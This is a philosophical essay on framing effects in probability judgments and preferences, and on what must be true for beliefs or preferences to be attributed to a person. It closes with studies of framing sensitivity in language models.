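People may take a question about an outcome as a hint that the outcome is likely, just as a speaker's wording can change a listener's beliefs. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute to the result. But the physicians in Tel Aviv knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, and such a hint should also have pushed the total for "survive" and "die" above 100%.

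Listing the parts of an outcome doesn't always raise estimates of its probability. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, people who read numerical probabilities for the parts judged the outcome less likely than did people who read a single figure for the whole. The effect was large among those who didn't mention the total when explaining their answers, and absent among those who did. Support theory is about evidence that people have to gather for themselves, whereas these participants only had to add the probabilities they were given.

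A rival explanation supposes that people do have one underlying probability for each event, but report it badly. In *The Bayesian Sampler*, a person estimates a probability by bringing instances to mind. Because she has only a few, she moves her answer towards 50%. If the underlying probability is p, she considers N instances, and α measures how strongly she corrects, her average answer is

(Np + α) / (N + 2α).

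*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* derives an excess over 100% of (M − 2)α / (N + 2α) for M possibilities, one of which must happen. This excess is zero for two possibilities and grows with each additional one, which matches the general pattern. But the formula doesn't fit the answers of the physicians in Tel Aviv. To produce their excess of 64 points with four outcomes, α / (N + 2α) would have to be 0.32, and then no average answer could be below 32%. The average for dying in hospital was 14%. The model could still fit if the physicians corrected less for some outcomes than for others, but that difference would need an explanation.

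### How many possibilities are there?

Estimates also depend on how a question divides up the possibilities. In 2003, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be hotter or that it won't, while the second suggests seven, one for each day. Someone who knows nothing about the weather and treats the possibilities as equally likely will say 50% in response to the first wording and about 14% in response to the second.

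Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most of these experiments with 603 Americans. The table gives the participants' average estimates, with the answer an equal split would give in brackets.

| Event | Wording that suggests two possibilities | Wording that suggests more |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 31.9% (50%) | 26.7% (14%) |
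| Michigan wins the scoring title in a league of seven | 27.7% (50%) | 25.1% (14%) |
| IBM's share price rises most among 30 stocks | 19.8% (50%) | 18.0% (3%) |
| The hottest day falls on a weekday | 56.8% (50%) | 66.9% (71%) |
| K.T., one of 100 applicants for 10 jobs, gets an offer | 59.9% (50%) | 47.5% (10%) |

Dividing the week into seven days raises the equal-split answer to the weekday question, and people's estimates rose too, so the longer division does not simply make people more cautious. The effect can also persist when people have some relevant knowledge. In K.T.'s case, participants had read part of a recommendation letter describing her as bright and hardworking.

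The effects were mostly smaller than in 2003. The difference for IBM was not statistically significant, and the one for Michigan was significant on only one of two tests. Fox and Rottenstreich had also found that 23% of people would give up a sure $10 for a chance of $50 if a named stock did best, compared with 11% when the wording suggested 30 possibilities. Ding and Feldman's figures were 21% and 24%, though their participants could not win the money.

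Fox and Robert Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start from an equal split and adjust it too little for what they know. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models the answer as a weighted mixture of the equal split and what the person knows. If the wording changes only the equal split, we can estimate the equal split's weight by dividing the change in people's answers by the change in the equal-split answer. For Sunday, the weight is 5.3 points out of 35.7, or about 15%. It is about 4% for IBM, 31% for K.T. and 47% for the weekday question, so the wording matters much more for some questions than for others.

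Even the smaller estimates are hard to accept as beliefs about the week. Someone with no reason to favour Sunday should give every day the same probability, but seven days at 31.9% each add up to 223%, and at 26.7% each they add up to 187%.

### Why this is harder to excuse than a changed preference

Tversky and Kahneman's traveller could ask a surveyor which mountain was taller, but there is no comparable way to check a preference. Estimates of the heart patient's chance of dying can be compared with published death rates for such patients, and all four groups in Tel Aviv gave estimates above those rates. A physician who learns this has a reason to change her estimate, whereas a student in the disease problem has no such reason to change her choice. But we can't tell from the published rates what the physician believed before she learned of them.

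Imprecision partly excuses these answers, as it did for preferences. A physician might believe only that gastroenteritis is between 15% and 30% likely, and give a figure from either end of that range. Whichever list she saw, she would still believe that the actress probably has something else. But if someone's estimates for four majors add up to 160%, imprecision could excuse any one of them but not all four, because at least one must be too high.

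Another difficulty concerns what a belief is. Many philosophers identify a proposition with a set of possible worlds, where a world is a complete way things could be. The proposition that it is raining in Paris, for example, is the set of worlds in which it is raining there. A person believes a proposition if it is true in every world her beliefs leave open.

If every patient either survives or dies, "85% survive" and "15% die" are true in exactly the same possible worlds. On the possible-worlds view of belief, they therefore express one proposition, so nobody can believe only one of them. This implies that a person who accepts one sentence and rejects the other is impossible rather than irrational. With reversed preferences, critics can at least say that a person ranks the same programmes in opposite orders.

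The view also implies that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, however hard it is to work out. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. The student who admires Cicero but not Tully is an easier case, because he doesn't know that the two names refer to the same person. Someone who knows that all patients either survive or die, and who can subtract 85 from 100, isn't missing a fact of that kind.

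### Settling one question after another

*Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List 2004) models a person who considers propositions one at a time. Her initial disposition toward each proposition is whether she would accept it if she considered it alone. She follows that disposition unless the propositions she has already accepted entail the new one or its negation. In that case, she accepts what they entail, even against her disposition.

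Suppose Lena would accept each of these on its own:

- **P:** The city runs the museum.
- **If P, then Q:** If the city runs the museum, it is closed on Mondays.
- **Not Q:** The museum is not closed on Mondays. (Lena thinks she once saw visitors there on a Monday.)

Her answer about Mondays depends on where she starts:

| Order in which Lena considers them | What she concludes |
|---|---|
| P; if P, then Q; Q | The museum is closed on Mondays |
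| Not Q; if P, then Q; P | It is open on Mondays, and the city doesn't run it |
| P; not Q; if P, then Q | It is open on Mondays, and the rule about city museums is false |

If a friend begins by mentioning that it's a city museum, Lena may conclude that they can't go on Monday. If the friend just asks whether it's open then, she may say yes. Gold and List hold that a framing effect requires two conditions:

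1. **The logical condition.** Two orders of considering the propositions lead her to opposite answers.
2. **The empirical condition.** Two ways of presenting the problem actually lead her to follow those orders.

They prove that a person meets the logical condition exactly when some propositions she would accept imply one answer and others imply the opposite. Neither set has to contain an obvious contradiction, so she could examine her opinions one by one and find nothing wrong.

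In the disease problem, a student might accept both that it isn't worth risking saving nobody and that it is unacceptable to condemn people to certain death. She chooses the sure programme if reading about lives saved brings the first principle to mind, and the gamble if reading about deaths brings the second to mind. Gold and List also cite evidence that people who reversed their preferences between bets spent more of their time looking at the payoffs when pricing the bets than when choosing between them. They concede that psychologists still need to find out how a change of wording can affect the order in which people consider such principles.

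So Lena has three definite opinions before anyone asks, and they can't all be true. In the disease problem, the student has opinions about rescue and death, but may have none about which programme is better. Joshua Knobe (2025) similarly argues in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* that framing effects come from stable intuitions that contradict one another. Knobe feels drawn to the sure programme in one version and the gamble in the other, but also feels that the right answer must be the same in both. The conflicting intuitions persist, much as a visual illusion does after we know about it.

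Knobe's experience fits the dispositions in Gold and List's model better than it fits the decision process, in which a person never accepts two contradictory propositions at once. The process therefore can't explain people who compare both versions and stand by both answers. It also doesn't explain why physicians say 50% or 69%, because the people in the model either accept a proposition or don't. Finally, it relies on earlier conclusions taking priority over later ones. Gold and List mention another possible rule, under which a person revises what she accepted earlier, so the same order could lead to a different answer.

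### What a person has in mind

In *The Logic of Framing Effects*, Berto and Özgün (2023) argue that a belief's content includes a topic as well as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "85% survive" is about surviving and "15% die" is about dying, so the two claims can differ in content even though they are true in the same worlds.

They also distinguish beliefs active in working memory, which holds the few things a person can think about at one time, from beliefs inactive in long-term memory. Roughly, a person actively believes a sentence if it is true in all the worlds her beliefs leave open and she has its topic in mind. She can therefore actively believe that 85% survive without actively believing that 15% die. In the summary of a 2026 talk, *I wasn't thinking about that!*, Berto and Özgün argue that this kind of framing is pervasive because it results from the structure of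 memory.

On this account, a person can have a settled belief before anyone asks about it, and the question determines whether she uses it. This fits the Stanford physicians. A physician with the short list surely knows that appendicitis causes pain in the lower right abdomen, and would say so if asked about appendicitis. She may just not be thinking of it when she estimates the probability of "none of the above".

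The logic is less help with the heart patient. A physician judging whether the patient will live for more than ten years must have in mind that he might not, and the logic describes which sentences she believes but not how confident she is. People who see both wordings at once have both topics in mind, so if they still judge the treatment differently under each, an inactive topic can't be the reason.

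The account also needs a way to identify topics that doesn't depend on people's answers. Surviving and dying seem so closely related that a patient who thinks about one may always think about the other. If we count them as different topics only because people respond to them differently, the difference in topic can't explain the difference in responses.

Logical omniscience remains a problem within a topic, too, because someone thinking about prime numbers does not thereby believe every truth about them. Moiseeva (2024), in *The logic of framing effects by Franz Berto and Aybüke Özgün*, proposes developing the logic further to deal with omniscience more fully.

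### Separate bodies of information

Fragmentation theories can keep the possible-worlds view of propositions while denying that one set of worlds represents everything a person believes. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis recalled once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He corrected the conflict when he noticed it. His explanation was that different fragments of these beliefs had guided him in different situations, and that he had never used all of them together.

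The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo develop this idea by asking what information a person can use for each task. Someone may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt", but immediately say yes when asked whether "dreamt" is one. She has the information for the second task but not for the first. We could describe her with a table that lists the information available to her for each task.

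Fragmentation explains how a person can seem to believe only one of two equivalent sentences. A question about survival may draw on a fragment that includes the figure for the treatment, while a question about deaths draws on one that doesn't. Within each fragment, she believes both sentences or neither. Fragments can also contain different probabilities. A physician might be 31% confident of gastroenteritis when considering a short list of diagnoses and 16% confident when considering a long one. Her probabilities could still add up to 100% each time.

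If fragmentation theorists are right, the question "What did she believe before we asked?" may have no answer until we specify a task. There can still be a definite fact about how she would answer each question, and some beliefs may be available for every task she is likely to face. On any walk through Princeton, for example, Lewis presumably believed that Nassau Street existed.

The theory has more trouble explaining the answers of the people who judged the four majors. They answered similar questions within one session, using the same kind of evidence, and nearly all of them had totals above 100%. A defender could say that each question drew on its own fragment, but if every new question may have its own fragment, the theory can fit any set of answers. It would become testable only if researchers could identify the fragments independently, perhaps by checking whether the same cue brings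 back the same information in unrelated tasks.

Separate fragments also don't explain why the totals were too high rather than too low. Support theory does, because it assumes that people give too little weight to unnamed possibilities. But the theory leaves open whether a physician had any level of confidence in her patient's survival before she read the question.

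## What must be true of a person for an attitude to be correctly attributed?

Whether the physician had any confidence in her patient's survival before she read the question depends partly on what confidence is. She may well have had none if confidence is a figure stored in memory, but if it is a tendency to answer and act in certain ways, she may have had it for years without putting a number on it. Similarly, anyone who concludes that she has no preference because her answers change with the wording is assuming something about what a preference is.

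Suppose Nora is seriously ill and can have either a new treatment or the usual one, whose results she knows well. On Monday a doctor tells her that 85% of patients on the new treatment survive at least five years, and she accepts it. On Tuesday, before treatment starts, another doctor tells her that 15% die within five years, and she refuses it. Nora can work out that the two figures are equivalent, and she knows that a computer picks the wording at random each day, so she has learned nothing new. If the doctors kept asking, her answer would keep changing with the wording. Philosophers who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether she prefers the new treatment.

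### Stored representations

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think that a belief is a representation stored in the mind. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, describes the usual metaphor, in which someone who believes that snow is white has "snow is white" in her "belief box", and someone who wants snow has a similar item in her "desire box". Slovic's account of constructed preferences suggests a similar picture, because it contrasts forming a preference with retrieving one.

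On this view, Nora's answers are only evidence of what she has stored. Perhaps she has a ranking that puts the new treatment first, and hearing about deaths kept her from using it on Tuesday. Perhaps she has two conflicting rankings in separate fragments of memory. Or she may have stored only simpler attitudes, such as a wish to live and a dread of dying, and worked out a ranking from them each day. In that case, she had no preference between the treatments before Monday.

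The theory is compatible with a great deal of frame-dependence, because a stored ranking still exists when something blocks it. A blocked ranking is hard to detect, but response times provide some evidence, since people should usually retrieve a stored answer faster than they can work one out. But most defenders of the theory add that a representation counts as a preference only if it tends to do what preferences do, such as guide choices. If Nora's ranking never influenced anything she did, they would have little reason to call it her preference.

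Schwitzgebel doubts that what is stored in a person's mind should settle what she believes. He imagines that a 22nd-century brain scanner finds a sentence in Andi's belief box meaning that giraffes are born six feet tall. Yet Andi would say that newborn giraffes are probably no more than three feet tall, and she would be surprised if a zookeeper told her that six feet is correct. Schwitzgebel thinks we should therefore deny that Andi believes giraffes are born six feet tall.

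### Dispositions

In Schwitzgebel's own theory, to have an attitude is mainly to match, well enough, the pattern of behaviour, feeling and thought that ordinary people regard as characteristic of it. He compares attitudes to personality traits. An outgoing person enjoys parties and talks readily to strangers, and no further fact hidden inside her makes her outgoing. Similarly, someone who prefers the new treatment would accept it, feel relieved that the hospital offers it, resent an insurer who refused to pay, and recommend it to a brother with the same illness.

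If this is right, a preference can be both constructed and already there. Someone might work out her answer afresh each time a doctor asks what she prefers, and still have had the preference beforehand, because she was always disposed to arrive at that answer. So evidence that people compute their answers on the spot does not show that they had no prior preference, though evidence that their answers vary counts more strongly against one.

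How much variation in a person's responses counts against an attribution depends on the reason for the variation. Dispositions show themselves only when conditions are normal, so if Nora would accept the new treatment under nearly any wording but refused on Tuesday because she had not slept, she still prefers it. Hearing about deaths is normal in a hospital, so a refusal caused by wording that mentions them can't be excused in the same way. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), suggests rejecting an excuse if accepting it would make the attribution useless. "Nora prefers the new treatment, except when somebody mentions dying" would be a poor guide to what she will do.

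If Nora's feelings and plans also follow the wording, she is what Schwitzgebel calls an in-between case. It is not quite right either to say or to deny that she prefers the new treatment. He gives the example of Villia, who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. For some purposes we can simply call Villia honest, and a clinic that only quotes survival figures can simply say that Nora prefers the new treatment. To describe her carefully, we would specify when she accepts it and when she doesn't. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have done this for all her dispositions, nothing about her attitude remains to be discovered.

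Nora's beliefs seem more settled than her preference. Schwitzgebel points out that believing there are eight planets involves nearly the same dispositions as believing that the number of planets is one less than nine. The same should be true of "85% survive" and "15% die". Whichever figure Nora has just heard, she would correct a nurse who said that half of patients survive, and she would accept the same bets on the outcome. She may feel more hopeful after hearing one figure than the other, but that feeling is a small part of what the belief involves.

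Philosophers disagree about in-between cases even when no preference is involved. In an example from Schwitzgebel, Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his route to work will be closed for a month, but he drives towards it anyway on each of the next two days. Some philosophers hold that Ben believes what he sincerely judges, so he believes that the bridge is closed and drives towards it out of habit. Others would go by how he acts, or hold that his belief shifts back and forth, or that he has two contradictory beliefs. On the first view, Nora prefers whatever she would endorse on reflection, but this doesn't settle what she prefers if her reflective judgment also changes with the wording.

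A defender of stored representations can explain Ben's behaviour by supposing that he stored the information and failed to retrieve it. Schwitzgebel's theory describes the pattern without explaining it, and critics often object that "Nora is disposed to refuse" does not explain why she refuses. Moore and Botterill (2023) also reject his account in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. Schwitzgebel replies in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* that the rival theory requires too many assumptions about how the mind is organised. He can accept that something inside Ben explains his driving, but he denies that we have to find it before we can attribute a belief.

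### The best overall interpretation

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett considered attitudes from the position of someone trying to understand another person. As Schwitzgebel summarises their view, to have a belief is to be prone to patterns of behaviour that attributing the belief usefully captures. An interpreter looks for the beliefs and desires that together make the most sense of everything the person says and does, so no single answer the person gives is decisive.

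Most of what Nora does makes sense. She keeps her appointments, asks about side effects and takes her pills, as we would expect of someone who wants to live and understands what her doctors tell her. Her conflicting answers are a small exception. Davidson went further and argued that we can recognise a person's error only if we find her mostly reasonable. Before we can say that Nora's answers conflict, we must conclude that by "die" she means dying and that she was talking about the same treatment on both days. We can conclude this only because her other remarks were mostly reasonable.

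This theory is therefore compatible with many framing effects, provided that they are confined to particular subjects. If Nora's answers changed with the wording on every subject, and her behaviour fitted none of them, an interpreter would have no reason to think that she meant anything in particular by her words, and so could not attribute any beliefs or preferences to her. The effects found in framing experiments are far more limited than this, because experimenters can call the answers inconsistent only if they assume that participants understand the question.

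The theory helps less in deciding which preference Nora has. One interpreter might say that she prefers the new treatment and that talk of death disrupts this preference, while another might say that she has no ranking. If both accounts fit her life equally well, Dennett would say that no further fact makes one of them right. His example is a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter from a customer, and hands back 11 cents. The boy has plainly made a mistake, but Dennett doubts that there must be a fact about exactly which false belief he has, such as that 25 minus 12 is 11 or that a dime and a penny make 13.

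An interpreter could also make Nora consistent by supposing that she wants to avoid any treatment that a doctor has just described in terms of how many patients die. But anybody could be made consistent by supposing a similar desire, so this interpretation would be reasonable only if the desire showed up elsewhere, for example if she would accept a slightly worse treatment to keep her doctor from mentioning deaths.

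### Judgments and improvisations

The philosopher Daniel Hausman proposed a stricter definition of preference in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). On his definition, Jill prefers x to y if she ranks x above y after considering everything she thinks is relevant to how much she values them. Hausman regards preferences as more like judgments than feelings. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) discuss his definition at length in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*.

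If Nora does not think that a doctor's choice of words bears on the value of a treatment, her two answers cannot both express preferences in Hausman's sense, and at least one was hasty or distorted. His definition allows choices, but not preferences, to depend on framing to any degree, because people often choose before they have thought about everything. If Nora considers everything and still reaches no ranking, or reaches a different one under each wording, we cannot correctly attribute a preference to her.

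The definition is less clear about people who have not done all that thinking, which is nearly everyone. If Nora must actually have considered everything relevant, then few participants in framing experiments have preferences about the options. If it is enough that she would reach a ranking after doing so, then her preference depends on thinking she has never done, and the wording that prompts this thinking might influence the ranking she reaches.

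Nick Chater's *The Mind Is Flat* (2018) denies that there is anything for such reflection to uncover. Chater argues that people improvise their beliefs, motives and preferences from moment to moment, along with their explanations for them. He discusses Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train in Tolstoy's novel. Nobody supposes that there is a hidden fact about her true motives beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater claims that there would be no such fact even if she were real and had survived, because whatever she told us would be another interpretation made up after the event.

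On Chater's view, Nora had no preference before the doctors spoke, so neither of her answers misreports one. This view is compatible with any amount of frame-dependence, but it has difficulty explaining why people are so often consistent. Chater answers that people improvise on the basis of what they have thought and done before, somewhat as judges decide new cases by precedent. If Nora remembers accepting the treatment on Monday, she has a reason to accept it again.

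Some support for Chater comes from Petter Johansson and Lars Hall's experiments on choice blindness. A participant chooses the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly swaps the pictures and asks for the reasons. Many participants don't notice the swap and explain why they picked the face they had rejected. Their explanations cannot be reports of what guided the choice. The experiments show much less about whether people have preferences, because someone can like one face slightly more and still be bad at remembering or explaining it.

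Johansson, Hall and Chater (2012), in *Preference Change through Choice*, accept that some preferences are immovable, remarking that no amount of experimental trickery could get people to favour a death sentence. Schwitzgebel could say that such people have a preference because they would resist in every normal situation, even if they improvised each refusal, just as a jazz pianist who improvises every solo can still have a recognisable style. Chater's evidence therefore counts more against the view that preferences are stored than against the view that they are dispositions. Where a person's improvised responses reliably agree, much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to call that pattern a preference.

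### A rational agent inside the person

These theories matter when somebody has to act on Nora's behalf. Behavioural economists who advise governments have often treated choices that depend on framing as mistakes and tried to work out what the person truly prefers. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised the "nudge", compare people's decisions with those they would have made if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Hausman calls this kind of correction preference purification.

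Infante and colleagues describe a medical version by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker. A physician must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, guided only by the patient's earlier survey answers, which contradict one another. Bleichrodt and colleagues would fit prospect theory to those answers, remove the distorted probabilities and the extra weight on losses, and use what remains to choose the treatment. They assume that a consistent set of values underlies the patient's inconsistent answers.

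Infante and colleagues object that purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, though they don't accuse economists of literally believing this. They argue that purification works only if error-free reasoning would give each person a single, context-independent ranking, and that nobody has explained what that reasoning is or why it should always produce one.

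They illustrate this with Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows everything about how fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Suppose his values don't settle how much enjoyment is worth how much health. He feels the same pull as Joe towards whatever is in front, and he would break no rule of reasoning by following it. So removing all of Joe's mistakes might leave his choices just as dependent on how the food is displayed.

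If a rational agent must rank every pair of options, the imaginary SuperReasoner would have to make up any missing preference, perhaps arbitrarily. But a preference that SuperReasoner has to make up is not one that Joe already has.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes by the person's own standards. For example, when energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest, though presumably they all want to pay less. Infante and colleagues' objection applies when a person has to weigh several things that matter to her, as Nora does.

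Hausman replied that we can identify a preference behind a biased choice without imagining an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, it seems fair to conclude that he prefers fruit to cake, even on days when he chooses cake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, ask why this regret should settle what Joe prefers. He regrets the cake when he looks at his waistline in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy one. Asking him which feeling reflects his true self won't help if his answer also depends on where he is when asked.

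Defenders can also avoid positing an inner agent, or any hidden process of perfect reasoning, by defining purified preferences as those a person would have if we made her attitudes consistent with as few changes as possible. If we know only that Nora accepted on Monday and refused on Tuesday, this definition doesn't determine which answer to discard, because discarding either is one change. But suppose she has also urged her brother to have the new treatment, dreads the side effects of the usual one, and has arranged her summer around the new treatment's schedule. Keeping the refusal would then require more changes than keeping the acceptance, so we should discard the refusal.

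This also seems to be the best way to understand Hausman's example. Joe's regret counts because it fits with much of the rest of his life, and it would count for less if he regretted skipping cakes as much as eating them. Infante and colleagues are right that nothing guarantees a true preference behind every biased choice, but their argument doesn't show that there is never one. Whether there is depends on how strongly a person's other attitudes favour one answer.

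### Feeling sure of a preference

Nora might tell her doctors that she knows what she wants. In *The feeling of preference*, Sela and Simonson (2025) argue that people can feel they know what they want without having had a preference beforehand. They asked some participants to recall a decision in which they had followed their own beliefs or values, such as returning a phone they had found on a train. The rest listed what they had drunk in the past 24 hours. Everyone then chose among three products, one of which was a compromise between two qualities. People with no clear preference tend to pick the compromise.

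In two experiments the product was a "skimble", which does not exist. Skimbles varied in "atmority" and "predorsity", and participants learned nothing about either except the usual range of values. In a further experiment, with binoculars, some participants imagined that they had years of experience with the product. These are the shares who chose the middle option:

| Product | Participants | Control group | After recalling a decision or imagining experience |
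|---|---|---|---|
| Free pen | 87 | 65.9% | 41.9% |
| Skimble | 84 | 82.2% | 64.1% |
| Skimble, repeated | 213 | 89.5% | 80.6% |
| Binoculars | 88 | 75.6% | 53.5% |

Neither skimble result quite reached statistical significance, though both were in the same direction. In the larger skimble experiment, participants also picked the statement that best explained their choice. Among those who had recalled a decision, 44.4% picked a vague intuition that their option was better or that one attribute mattered more, compared with 31.4% of the control group.

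None of these people can have had a preference about atmority before the experiment. If the feeling is equally common wherever people have no earlier preference, it is weak evidence of one. Even if everyone with an earlier preference had the feeling, it would multiply the odds of such a preference by only about 3.2 (1/0.314), raising a probability of 50% to about 76%. This limit applies to vague intuitions about unfamiliar products, and a strong feeling about something familiar may be much better evidence. The participants may also have been accurately reporting a preference they had just formed.

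People also draw conclusions about their preferences from what they have chosen. Someone with two jackets they like and room for only one could choose the one to keep or reject the one to give away, with the same result. In *Framing affects postdecision preferences through self-preference inferences (and probably not dissonance)*, Yang and Teow (2024) found that after rejecting one of two attractive options, people preferred the remaining one by a wider margin than if they had chosen it. They ran 13 preregistered experiments, seven of which had a total of 6,248 participants. They attribute the effect to people seeing a rejection as more revealing of what they truly like. They found no support for the older idea that people adjust their preferences to relieve the discomfort of a hard decision. Other experiments with consumer goods have found stronger preferences after choosing than after rejecting,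 so the direction of the effect may depend on the task.

Chen and Risen warn in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that such experiments are easy to misread. Suppose someone rates two posters 6 out of 10, but the ratings are rough and she likes the first a little more. She will probably choose the first, and her next ratings will probably put it ahead, although her preference has not changed. Yang and Teow used several methods to allow for this kind of noise. The timing also complicates their explanation, because an inference from a completed choice can't account for a change that came before the choice. Lee and Holyoak (2024) found that people's valuations of the options move apart while they are still deciding, and then partly move back.

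People sometimes consider why they made a choice when they infer their preferences from it. In the five experiments reported in *How Self-Control Shapes the Meaning of Choice* (2017), participants who were thinking about self-control were less likely to treat their choices as a sign of their preferences. This makes sense, because a dieter might order a salad without liking salad. Nora could similarly allow for the doctor's wording, but only if she noticed that it had influenced her.

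If she doesn't notice, she may falsely conclude from Monday's answer that she wanted the new treatment all along. But if she then tells her family, makes plans and no longer changes her answer with the wording, she will have acquired the dispositions of someone who prefers it. By Wednesday, she could be right to feel that she prefers the new treatment, but wrong to think she already did on Monday morning.

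### Familiar matters

Outside the laboratory, people routinely attribute attitudes to one another, and they are often right. If someone brings a colleague coffee every morning because he thinks she prefers it to tea, she usually drinks it. It would be odd for such predictions to succeed so regularly if people did not have the preferences attributed to them.

Some of the evidence supports this objection. Wording influenced basketball experts less than other people, and anchoring changed the prices students put on hearing an unpleasant noise but not how they ranked it among other annoyances. Sela and Simonson exempt habitual preferences from their argument, such as that of a shopper who always buys reduced-fat milk. Framing studies also tend to use options that are unfamiliar or closely balanced, where friends and relatives would hesitate to predict a person's choice.

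However, familiarity doesn't always protect people. Experienced physicians were as susceptible as patients to the wording of the lung cancer statistics. The endowment effect occurs even with something as ordinary as a mug. Infante and colleagues also cite an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who let workers choose a free snack for delivery a week later. The options included familiar foods such as apples and Mars bars. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same.

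Successful predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because everyday circumstances change so little. Suppose a shopper regularly buys beef labeled "80% lean", and a friend correctly predicts her purchases for years while the label stays the same. The friend has found a real pattern, but can't tell from those purchases whether the shopper would choose the same beef if the label read "20% fat". To find out, experimenters would have to vary the wording of choices that people make routinely and follow the same people over time.

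The snack experiment suggests that a broad attribution is safer than a narrow one. We can correctly say at either time of day that a worker likes both apples and Mars bars, and wants something more filling when he is hungry. But if we say that he would rather have an apple next Thursday, that may stop being true by late afternoon.

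## What follows for attributing beliefs and preferences to language models?

A language model is a program trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions. Models' answers can change with the wording of a question, sometimes by more than people's do. Whether this counts against attributing beliefs or preferences to a model depends first on whether the wordings describe the same thing, and in several experiments they don't quite. Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and many had to answer without reasoning first, so the exact numbers may not hold for newer models.

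### Are the prompts equivalent?

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports one of the largest shifts. Wang and Zhang gave 82 models two versions of a prompt about a vote between options A and B. In the first version, you survive if you choose A, but you die if you choose B and fewer than 50% of people choose B. In the second, those who choose B die if more than 50% of people choose A, and everyone survives if more than 50% choose B. Each model answered each version 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of responses to the first version and 68.8% of responses to the second. The rate rose from 0% to 100% for Mistral's models and from 25% to 35% for DeepSeek's.

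The two versions, which Wang and Zhang call logically equivalent, are equivalent only if the reader fills in what each one leaves out. The first guarantees that people who choose A survive, while the second leaves out what happens to them if A wins and what happens in an exact tie. The first gives the rules only for "you", so the reader has to work out that other people who choose B are in danger too. Someone who wants to save others therefore has a clearer reason to choose B in the second version.

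Even if both prompts stated every outcome, the wording could affect a rational voter's choice. B is safe if most other people choose it, and they are presumably reading the same words. If the second version makes B sound like the natural choice, each reader has reason to expect more votes for B.

A setting called temperature may also have exaggerated the shift. Before giving a one-word answer, a model computes a probability for each word it could give. At a temperature of 1, it picks words with those probabilities. Wang and Zhang set the temperature to 0.1, which raises the odds between any two words to the tenth power. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model would choose B 40% of the time under one wording and 60% under the other. Its odds on B are 2 to 3 and 3 to 2, and raising them to the tenth power gives probabilities of about 2% and 98%. So a near-total reversal may come from a modest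 change in a model's probabilities. A model also gives mostly the same answer at such a low temperature, so 20 answers from it provide little more information than one.

Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, compared people with eleven models on 1,000 real texts, each with a clear sentiment. They reworded every text in a positive or negative light and had people and models judge its sentiment. All the models responded to the rewording somewhat as people did, with correlations of at least 0.52, and the GPT models resembled people least. Positive rewording influenced both people and models more than negative rewording. These results don't show that the people or the models made a mistake, because rewording a text in a more positive light may really make its sentiment more positive.

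Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used prompts that come closer to strict equivalence in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. They wrote 240 scenarios about decisions such as whether to have a treatment or make an investment. Each prompt gave either the chance of a good outcome ("80% chance of success") or the chance of missing it ("20% chance of not succeeding"), and two people checked that nothing else differed. The researchers asked seven models whether to go ahead, and the models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Their answers differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases, ranging from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini. In a follow-up with three of the models, answers differed much more often between the two wordings than between repeats of the same wording.

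Models also show a large framing effect in problems like the disease problem. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, described threats to people, money, equipment and forest as gains or as losses. The share of sure choices was between 27 and 79 percentage points lower when the prompt described losses. But their outbreak prompts are incomplete in the same way as the original problem, since one mentions only the 200 people saved and the other only the 400 who die. Completing such descriptions more than halved the effect in people, so incomplete descriptions may also cause some of the effect in models.

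### Questions with a correct answer

A wrong answer can't be justified as a reasonable inference from a prompt's wording if the prompt contains everything needed to answer correctly. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) gave six models 300 problems that compare two people's spending, time or actions. The models had to determine whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. Some prompts had a neutral question, and others had a direct question about whether one person had spent more, less or the same.

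Models tended to repeat the comparative word in the prompt even when it was wrong. On neutral prompts, they almost never answered "equal" when the totals differed, but on prompts containing "equal", they did so in up to 94% of such cases. They made other mistakes even on neutral prompts. With one neutral prompt, the small model Qwen2.5-3B answered "more" in 93% of the cases where that was wrong, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 26%.

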